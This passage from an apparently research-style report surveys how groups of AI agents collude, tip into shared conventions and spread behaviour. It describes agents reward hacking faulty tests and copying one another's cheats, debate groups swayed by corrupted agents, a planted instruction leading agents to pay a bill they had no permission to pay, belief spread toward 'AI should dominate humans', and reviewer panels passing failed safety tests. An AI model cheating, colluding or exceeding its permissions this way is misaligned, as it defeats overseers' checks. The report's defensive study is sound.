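| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | knowledge of what members want, and a punishment strategy | 3 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | a way to broadcast the same message to everyone | 3 |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | cryptography | 6 |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | cryptography and a trusted list of members' public keys | 8 |

A punishment strategy is a way for the other members to make everyone worse off than if they had all followed the rules. In the last three rows, the result is only approximate, so a member might still gain a tiny amount by cheating. The conditions are worst-case limits, so when a group falls short of one, some arrangements fail but others may still work.

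The last row means that the eight colluders would gain almost nothing by breaking the rules, provided the same was true with a trusted mediator. It doesn't mean that one honest agent can outvote them. Colluders are easier to handle than arbitrary faults because they have something to lose. In one of their proofs, Abraham and colleagues represent a colluder as a faulty machine that is afraid of detection. In the fourth row, each additional colluder requires only one more member, compared with three for each additional arbitrary fault.

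For AI agents, the first row is the safest guide because the operator can use it without knowing what the agents want. Copies that don't mind punishment, perhaps because their sessions are about to end, are better counted as arbitrary faults.

### Votes and debates with corrupted agents

Experiments with language models show the predicted collapse most clearly in simple votes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a voting rule that uses only final answers and treats all agents and answers alike can't work reliably both when a minority of agents is dishonest and when a slight majority is. If three of five agents give one answer and two give another, such a rule can't identify the honest group.

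The paper tested groups of five copies by telling some of the copies that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. The table shows the groups' accuracy on puzzles that involve tracking seven objects as they change places.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote | Llama 3.3 70B, shared reasoning | Llama 4 Scout, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 95.3% |
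| 2 | 93.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 65.6% | 83.6% |

Llama 3.3 failed when three of the five copies were corrupted, exactly as the theory predicts. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy barely declined at that point because it often ignored the false hint. It solved 78.1% of these puzzles even with all five copies corrupted, so many of the copies counted as corrupted were voting honestly. On a set of logic puzzles where it was more easily misled, its accuracy fell from 82.0% with two corrupted copies to 21.1% with three.

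In the shared-reasoning method, the agents took turns adding short passages to the same unfinished answer, then voted on several answers produced this way. An honest agent could correct an error before the group settled on a conclusion, and later agents would read the correction. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to rules that ignore the reasoning. The method depends on the corrupted agents responding to good arguments, as these did, but agents determined to deceive might not.

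Ordinary debate, in which agents read each other's complete answers and revise their own, helped much less. Averaged across five models and six question sets, it was 4.0 percentage points more accurate than a simple vote when most agents were corrupted, but 5.2 points less accurate when a minority were.

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied groups of five, but added an orchestrator, an agent that read the debate and gave the final answer. With GPT-4o, one colluding agent turned 15% of correct answers into wrong ones, two turned 17% and three turned 28%. A simple vote would probably have done worse against three, because the orchestrator could compare the evidence behind the answers. In one case it sided with two honest agents against three that had read forged documents. Newer models resisted better. Three colluders succeeded on 7% of questions with GPT-5 and 3% with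 GPT-6 Astra.

Three agents that each chose their own wrong answer succeeded only 11% of the time, so three that agreed on one were two and a half times as effective. Three that told different lies to different partners did worst, at 6%. This behaviour makes Byzantine faults hard to handle in theory, but here it split support between several wrong answers. When the researchers corrupted the orchestrator, the attack always succeeded. The critical number was therefore one for an attacker who could choose which agent to corrupt, and more than three for an attacker limited to the debaters. These figures come from fewer than 100 questions per model.

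Debate also made some harmful actions more likely. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agents had permission only to update an address, but a planted instruction led them to a bill. An agent working alone read the bill and didn't pay it. In the group of five, two agents initially recommended paying, the other three agreed during the debate, and the orchestrator sent the money.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between three agents, the size at which one liar can prevent Byzantine agreement but not a correct majority vote. The results below are for difficult mathematics problems that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly. With three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B, at least one ended up with a wrong answer on 14% of these problems. When one copy argued for a wrong answer, this rose to 31%. Replacing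 one of the two remaining honest copies with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, lowered it to 6%. This supports mixing models, although the new model may just have been better at mathematics. With GPT-4.1, the liar raised the figure on the same kind of problem only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

### Reaching agreement without a judge

Groups that have to agree by themselves often fail with far fewer liars than the theory allows. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked copies of two small Qwen models to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. No agent had a preference about which number the group chose. Even with no liars, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 75% of runs when its instructions didn't mention liars, but in 59% when the instructions warned that there might be some.

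The researchers then added between one and four liars to eight honest copies of the larger model. In theory, nine agents can tolerate two faults, but a single liar was enough to make the success rate collapse. The groups usually ran out of time without reaching a decision, and they rarely settled on an invalid result, even with four liars. For a safety check, failing to decide is better than deciding wrongly, provided that no decision means no approval.

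Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. The liars tried to pull the honest agents towards opposite ends of the range. Fifteen honest agents should be able to tolerate seven liars, since the total of 22 agents equals 3 × 7 + 1. In one set of experiments, with ten runs for each number of liars, the honest agents agreed in seven runs with no liars, one run with two liars and three runs with four. With six liars they never agreed, even after 30 rounds.

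These results are consistent with the theory, which says only that a suitable procedure exists. The agents didn't have one and were just told to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. When Anand and Pappas added a standard filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the honest agents agreed in nearly every run. The filter still worked when they set it for six liars and there were fewer. It even worked with more than seven liars, but only because these liars always proposed extreme values. Liars that proposed moderate values could have got past it.

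Agents can also filter arguments if they judge them for themselves. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, connected four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar that always claimed to be completely confident. When the agents weighted answers by their senders' stated confidence, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. When each agent scored the answers itself and discarded up to three that it rated below its own, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. One liar in seven is well within the theoretical limit, but weighting by stated confidence failed because it let the liar decide how much its own answer counted.

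It is also unclear whether adding honest agents dilutes a liar's influence. In *MAD-Spear* (2025), reducing the share of malicious agents in a debate from a quarter to a sixth didn't weaken the attack, because the honest agents still came to believe the wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, at most 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. The number of liars a group can tolerate therefore depends heavily on how easily its honest members change their minds.

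## How a few agents turn the rest

Agents influence each other by example as well as by argument. Researchers can measure this influence by counting how many peers an agent must see doing something before it does the same. They can also measure the critical fraction, which is the share of committed agents needed to change a whole population's behavior. The two measures can give very different results. A person might adopt a new word only after most of their recent partners have used it, but a committed quarter of the population may be enough to make everyone adopt it.

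The relationship between the two numbers depends on how the behaviour spreads. In *simple contagion*, every exposure has some chance of converting an agent, as with an infectious disease. One agent can start an epidemic if each convert converts more than one other agent on average. In *threshold contagion*, an agent changes only after enough others have, like the people in Granovetter's crowd. A small group may then convert almost nobody, while a slightly larger one converts everybody.

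Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how much a single peer can influence a model's answer. They had seven open-weight models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then reconsidered. They scored the peer's influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift towards the peer's answer). Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5.

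The result depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Gemma 27B was the most easily persuaded, even though it nearly always gave the same answer when working alone, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a model will resist persuasion. In roughly one case in ten, the exchange strengthened the listener's preference for its own answer. These tests show that one peer can often change an agent's judgement, but they don't establish what happens in a population, where the next peer may argue the other way.

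### The naming game

Much of the evidence on populations comes from the *naming game*, in which agents try to agree on a word for something. The classical version works as follows:

1. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows.
2. Two agents meet at random, and one of them says a name from its list.
3. If the other agent knows that name, they have agreed, and both delete every other name from their lists.
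4. If the other agent doesn't know the name, it adds it to its list.

Each agent tries only to match its current partner, but one name usually takes over the whole population. Researchers then add committed agents that always say a different name.

Suppose a few committed agents say A and everyone else says B. An ordinary agent that hears A adds it to its list, but deletes it if the next speaker says B. To give up B, it has to hear A twice in a row, not counting the turns when it speaks itself. If 3% of speakers say A, two in a row say A about once in 1,100 times. If 10% say A, it happens once in 100 times. Each convert also starts saying A, which makes the next conversion easier. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on this model which found that a committed minority of 10% can overturn a convention.

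In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues ran a similar game with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people in random pairs named a pictured face. They earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know the size of the group. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on another.

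In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and an average of 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one comparison, having one more confederate was enough to make most of the others switch.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use whichever name has worked best with their recent partners. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted their subjects' behaviour. Suppose 20% of a large group is committed to the new name. By chance, about 1.2% of the others will have met mostly users of that name in their last 12 rounds, and so will switch to it. (This counts half of those who met six users of each name.) The share using the new name rises to about 21% and stays there.

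If 25% of the group is committed, 3.4% of the others switch at first. That raises the share using the new name to 27.6%, so 5.4% of the others now switch, which raises the share to 29%, and this continues until everyone has switched. In this calculation, the critical fraction is about 24%, and Centola and colleagues got 24.3% in simulations of large groups. A committed quarter of the group is enough to convert everyone else, even though ordinary members switch only after at least half of their recent partners have used the new name.

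The critical fraction is lower if people remember fewer than five rounds, and it stays well below one half even if they remember more than 100. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. Their subjects had little reason to care which name the group adopted, and people may be slower to abandon a convention that matters to them.

Iacopini and colleagues found much smaller critical fractions by changing two features of the classical game. Their agents can meet in larger groups, and agents that agree on a name delete the alternatives with probability β, which is 1 in the classical game. In simulations based on contacts between 327 people at a French high school, one committed agent (0.3% of the population) converted everyone in about 95% of runs when β was 0.336. When β was 1, the new name hardly spread.

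A lower β makes agents more reluctant to settle on one name, which gives the new name time to build up. When β is 1, each agreement on the old name makes everyone taking part drop the new one. At a lower β, many agents keep both. If β is lower still, the two names coexist and neither replaces the other. These results come from one theoretical model, so they show that very small critical fractions are possible, but not how common they are.

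### Language models in the naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a game in which both partners name a letter at the same time. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last few rounds, usually five, and never mentioned a wider population. Groups of 24 copies still settled on a shared letter.

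Groups of copies also favoured one letter, even though individual models with no history chose Q and M about equally often. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B favoured M because the model responded slightly differently when Q and M were swapped in its history, and these small differences added up over many rounds. Ashery and colleagues call the favoured letter the strong convention and the other the weak one.

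The critical fraction depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. It could be as low as 2% with Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama 2 70B, a majority of 16 agents in 24. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents, so there was no stable convention to overturn.

These figures also depend on the game's setup. For most of the models, the population had to change within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The prompt asked each model to predict a player's next move, and the researchers treated that prediction as the agent's own choice.

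In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues extended the game to networks of up to 100,000 agents. Asking a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they reused policies from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). A policy is a table that gives the probability of choosing each of two words for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five rounds. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and picks a word at random with those probabilities. The policies came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and covered eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she".

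In Ashery and colleagues' groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues also tested networks in which agents met only their neighbours. On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five links, while 2.5% had 36 or more. Such well-connected agents are called *hubs*.

The tipping tests used 10,000 agents whose memories contained only successful rounds with one word. The researchers made some agents always use the other word and looked for the critical fraction, the smallest share of such agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table shows the median critical fraction across models and words.

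| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with few links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The three figures for the most uneven network represent almost the same share of the interactions. Agents there had 8.64 links on average, and those with more links played more often. The best-connected 2.6% had about 54 links each, or 16% of the total. The 35% with the fewest links had about four each, also roughly 16% of the total. Agents placed at random need to make up 16% of the population to have 16% of the links. The outcome of this game apparently depended on how often the committed agents took part, so an operator who only counts agents could badly underestimate the influence of a few busy ones.

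The choice of model mattered at least as much as position. The next table gives median critical fractions for committed agents in random positions, leaving out conventions that collapsed by themselves.

| Model | Strong convention, all agents linked | Strong convention, four links each | Weak convention, all agents linked | Weak convention, four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
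| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Populations with few links were usually easier to tip, with Llama the main exception, so tests in which everyone can meet everyone may make a system look safer than it is. In 15 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, the original convention collapsed with no committed agents, while in 27 others, overturning it required at least 95% of the population to be committed. None of the four models is recent, and a real agent's memory can hold much more than five rounds of a word game.

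### One accepted cheat

Reward hacking means getting a passing score on a test by exploiting flaws in the grading. It can help an agent immediately, whatever the others do, whereas a new word in the naming game is useless to an agent until its partners use it too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

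Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each program labelled as accepted or rejected.

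| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first peer's example had by far the largest effect and was often enough to turn these models. It raised GPT-4.1's rate by 77 percentage points, and two more examples added only eight.

Agents sometimes also cheated without seeing another agent do so. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone with the basic instructions. The instructions for teams added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The added sentence therefore probably explains most of the 44% in the table.

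The label on a cheat also affected how often agents copied it. Copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. But agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

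Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. This resistance may not extend to other models from the same developer. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed agents five passing programs from a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. The teammate usually cheated by adding a file that made failed tests appear as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its own submissions, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 failed a problem and could try again, it cheated in about 15% to 25% of cases, depending on how many of the teammate's programs it had seen. A single attempt may therefore be a poor test of whether an agent will copy a cheat.

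In networks of 256 agents, Vaid also planted one cheater and 64 agents that always submitted honest code. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first of two problems, 11% of ordinary agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The planted cheater can't have directly caused most of the early cheats, because it had only six neighbours, and 11% of each network's 191 ordinary agents is about 21. One likely cause of the others is seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one example of cheating isn't always enough to make others cheat.

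Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. This is weak evidence for simple contagion, in which seeing one cheater is enough, because random links should help cheating reach parts of the network that haven't seen it. If agents needed to see two or more cheaters, cheating should spread better in clustered networks. The experiment was too small to be confident of the difference.

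### What warnings can do

In the networks where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The warnings identified the faulty test and repeated the rule against cheating. They worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

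The number of warnings also mattered. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. An objection also had to appear where agents would take notice of it. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A note above an honest agent's own code barely changed the number who cheated, from 81 to 78, although in that experiment the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

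Cheating could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents that had seen an empty record on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of the effect, as long as the new agent can't read the old record.

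### When a threshold appears

Whether a population has a critical fraction depends largely on how strongly the unconverted agents draw others back. In the naming game, each meeting with the majority gives a wavering agent a reason to return to the old word, so a minority has to be large enough to overcome the majority's influence. In Vaid's experiments, honest programs didn't draw agents back because they failed the faulty test. Seeing them fail even encouraged cheating, though warnings gave the honest agents some influence.

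Honest work can have the same effect if it succeeds. Suppose each coder sees *k* passing programs from the previous coder, and a small share *x* of them cheat. Let θ₁ be the chance that a coder cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and *u*₀ the chance that it solves the problem honestly after seeing none. The coder sees one cheat with a probability of about *kx*, so it produces a passing cheat with a probability of about *kx*θ₁ and an honest pass with a probability of about *u*₀. From one coder to the next, the share of cheats is therefore multiplied by about:

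*R* = *k*θ₁/*u*₀

Hu and colleagues prove that a small share of cheaters grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For example, when *k* is five, θ₁ is 10%, and coders can solve 80% of the problems honestly, *R* is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they can solve only 30%, *R* is about 1.7 and cheating spreads from even a tiny share, so there is no critical fraction.

Their experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Across all the problems, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats. But on problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more and more, and justified the cheat with increasingly persuasive comments in their code.

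*R* only describes how agents react to a single cheat. Suppose each coder sees five programs and cheats exactly when at least three of them are cheats, and that cheats and honest programs pass equally often. *R* is then zero. But if 60% of the programs are cheats, 68% of the next set will be, and the share keeps rising. If 40% are cheats, the share falls to 32% and keeps falling. The threshold is one half, which an experiment with one planted cheat would never reveal.

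A strong preference for one option can also remove a threshold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents which of two opinions every other agent held, then asked them to choose. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. The chance that an agent chose A was close to:

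*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*c*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *c* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the model's bias towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose *c* is 2 and 95% of a large population holds B. If *h* is 0.1, about 4% of agents choose A in the next round, and the population stays with B. If *h* is 0.4, 12% choose A in the next round, and the share rises to 19%, 29%, 49% and 82% in the rounds after that.

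More generally, a population can keep an opinion it is biased against only if *c* is above 1 and the size of the bias is below √(1 − 1/*c*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*c*))/*c*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When *c* is 2, this limit is about 0.27. Enough committed agents can turn the population permanently if the bias is below the limit. Otherwise, the population returns to its preferred opinion once they leave.

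De Marzo and colleagues tested 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, which normally favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 35 stubborn agents joined them and insisted on the other view, the copies switched. The stubborn agents made up 41% of the group, far more than the few hubs needed to change a word. The copies kept the new view after the stubborn agents left, so operators may not be able to reverse a change by removing the agents that started it. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

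Such outcomes are at least partly predictable. De Marzo and colleagues used *c* and *h* to calculate tipping points close to those in their simulations. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues predicted tipping points in human groups in 2021 from measurable features of the population.

### From open cheating to deliberate deception

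Conventions and coding tests each leave out an important part of deliberate deception. In the naming game, no rule forbids either word and no overseer objects to a change, so an agent has little reason to resist switching. The critical fractions found for words could therefore be too low for harmful acts that a model's training discourages. They could also be too high for acts that benefit each agent immediately, as cheating did.

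Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, but they cheated in code that anyone could read. Each cheat worked without help from other agents, so the critical number was one. Cheating became more common as it spread between agents, but they had no shared plan to hide.

Contagion would matter more for a strategy that does need several agents. In the panel of nine reviewers, five dishonest votes pass a failed safety test. If each reviewer is independently dishonest 9% of the time, at least five are dishonest about once in 1,800 panels. But if one reviewer votes dishonestly where the others can see it, and each of the other eight is then dishonest 86% of the time, as often as GPT-4.1 copied an accepted cheat, the failed test passes in more than 99% of panels. Nobody has shown that reviewers would copy a false verdict this readily. Collecting the votes before anyone can see them would prevent this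 kind of copying.

Secrecy probably slows the spread of deception or resistance among agents. Agents can't copy a lie they don't recognise as one, and if many agents can see an example, overseers may see it too. The experiments on words and code didn't require agents to hide what they were spreading, so they can't show how much secrecy slows the spread.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to deliberate harm. They tested whether one agent could spread an ideology through a team of six coding agents. Its instructions were to promote a belief, and an algorithm had refined their wording over many rounds to make the belief spread. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief by the end.

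Harmful beliefs generally spread less than benign ones, such as concern for whales. Copies of DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, but copies of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Beliefs also spread poorly beyond the first agent's direct contacts. When the first agent could message only one teammate, that teammate seldom converted the others.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions made the agents almost immune to such ideas. The agents spreading beliefs in these tests did so openly and often in strange language, which would have made them easy to recognise from the warning. An agent that quietly marked a failed safety test as passed would be harder to spot.

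## How large a group can still agree and work together

A few committed agents can change a whole population's choice only if the other agents follow one another closely enough to agree on one option. Agents in very large groups may not do this, so a coalition large enough to carry out a plan can still be too large to agree on one.

### A choice between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) looked for this limit in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, using a simple choice between two opinions, named k and z. They released their first results in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026. The group started evenly split. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others and their opinions, then replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing, and they were not instructed to follow the majority.

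The experiment covered ten models. In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, copies of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimous agreement in every run, while copies of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

The chance that an agent chose k was close to the conformity formula from the last section, without the bias:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is again the lead, the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. The *majority force* β is the strength of conformity, called *c* in the earlier formula, and is unrelated to the β of the naming game. An agent picks at random when β is zero and always joins the majority when β is very large. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

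Suppose 60% of a large group supports k, so the lead *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 55%, so the lead shrinks and the group stays split. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, so the lead grows until about 98% support k. The transition is at β = 1 because tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m* when *m* is small, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1.

Unanimity takes a stronger majority force. De Marzo and colleagues put the crossover near β = (log *N*)/2 for a group of *N* agents, using natural logarithms. A rough argument gives the same value. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so about *N*e^(−2β) agents disagree with the majority at any time. If that number is below one, the group soon becomes unanimous. If it is much higher, all the dissenting agents have to return to the majority at once by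 chance, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. A group reaches its size limit when β drops to (log *N*)/2. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and close to 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required 3.5 in a group of 1,000, the largest tested, so the researchers found no limit.

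The researchers also tested a group above the limit, 150 copies of Llama 3 70B. When the copies failed to agree, the researchers divided them by opinion and let each part try again. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One stable group had 25 members.

Poor counting doesn't explain the limit on group size. When asked which letter was more common in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow the majority even in groups of 20.

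All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the limit rose steeply with scores on general tests of ability, so the figures are probably too low for current models. They are also imprecise, because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents in only one run, and two of five wordings of the instructions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve. The final version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000. News reports compared this with the 150 or so relationships a person can supposedly maintain. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only lists of choices.

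### Whether newer models have a limit

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the study of 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found no such decline. In groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 copies of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly with size, while the model's bias, *h*, fell. The researchers suggest that the model gives less weight to its own view when the list of other agents' views is longer.

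The two studies used nearly the same procedure, but they differ in at least two ways that could matter. The second used newer models, and it measured the effect of group size on three real controversies, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, while the first used meaningless letters. Nobody seems to have tested the old models on the controversies or the new models on the letters. The newer models are the more likely explanation, because both studies found that more capable models generally follow the majority more closely.

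The disagreement's implications for a natural ceiling depend on how complete the agreement has to be. The table applies the formulas above to a group with no bias whose majority force doesn't change with size.

| Majority force β | Share of a very large group on the winning side | Largest group that soon becomes unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no lasting majority | only tiny groups, by chance |
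| 1.1 | 75% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 400 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 3,000 |

A constant β therefore still limits unanimity, but not the size of a group that can hold a large majority. A limit on group size exists for large majorities only if β falls below 1 as the group grows, as it did for some of the older models. If the newer results hold up, current models either have no such limit or have one above 500 agents.

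Most of the strategies in this report don't need unanimity. With a majority force of 1.5, a group of 200 agents is ten times too large to become unanimous quickly, but about 186 of them would still settle on the same option, so a plan that needs 150 could go ahead. The limit on unanimity protects mainly against weakest-link strategies, such as a false story that every witness has to tell.

Choosing between two options is also unusually easy. In the number game that Berdoz and colleagues ran with small Qwen models, the success rate with no liars fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16, even though the agents could message each other. A coalition that has to choose among many plans may therefore reach its size limit long before one that has to answer yes or no.

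Other evidence suggests that groups which talk tend towards agreement. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements. Agents began undecided and grew more convinced as they interacted, and they drew each other towards their views more strongly than they drove each other away. In the magnet model behind both De Marzo studies, this corresponds to a majority force above 1.

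### How sound agents settle on a bad choice

A group can agree on the wrong answer. Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split on gender always settled on self-identification, as the model normally does. When 70% of the copies started with the opposite view, some groups returned to the model's usual preference and others abandoned it. When 90% did, almost every group adopted the view the model normally rejects. None of the agents was stubborn or hostile, and any of them would have given the model's usual answer if questioned alone.

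About 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B in this way. The figure was similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The trap may be harder to escape in larger groups, because the bias that would pull a group back is weaker in them. When β is 2, a group can stay trapped only if its bias is below about 0.27, so a group whose bias shrank from 0.3 to 0.2 as it grew might no longer recover. The values 0.3 and 0.2 are invented for illustration, but the direction of the change matches what De Marzo and colleagues measured.

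Agents conform on questions that have a right answer as well as on political ones, where they may have no firm view to defend. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers, based on Solomon Asch's studies of people in the 1950s. Models that always judged the length of a line correctly when alone began to give the wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. They conformed more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

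Zou found that communication made groups more accurate at mathematics, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This result may differ from those of the conformity experiments because Zou's agents exchanged messages and could give reasons, while the agents in those experiments saw only what others had chosen.

Discussion doesn't help if the decisive facts never come up. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew some facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or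 didn't press it once the others seemed to agree. A coalition that needs to pool secret information would face the same difficulty, though apparently much less with the strongest model.

### When larger groups become predictable

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, every agent saw the whole group. Real agents often deal with only a few others, which changes the effect of group size. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that when all agents react to the same overall figure, one average agent can approximate them, with an error that shrinks as 1/√*N*. When agents react only to their neighbours, the error may persist however large *N* becomes. A curve such as *P*(*m*) is therefore a poor guide to agents that meet in pairs.

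*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* examined such agents in the naming game, using the tables of stored probabilities described in the last section. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds, so a larger population didn't make its memory any longer or more confusing. Nearly all the populations agreed on a word, however large they were. Size affected which word won. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" changed as follows:

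| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

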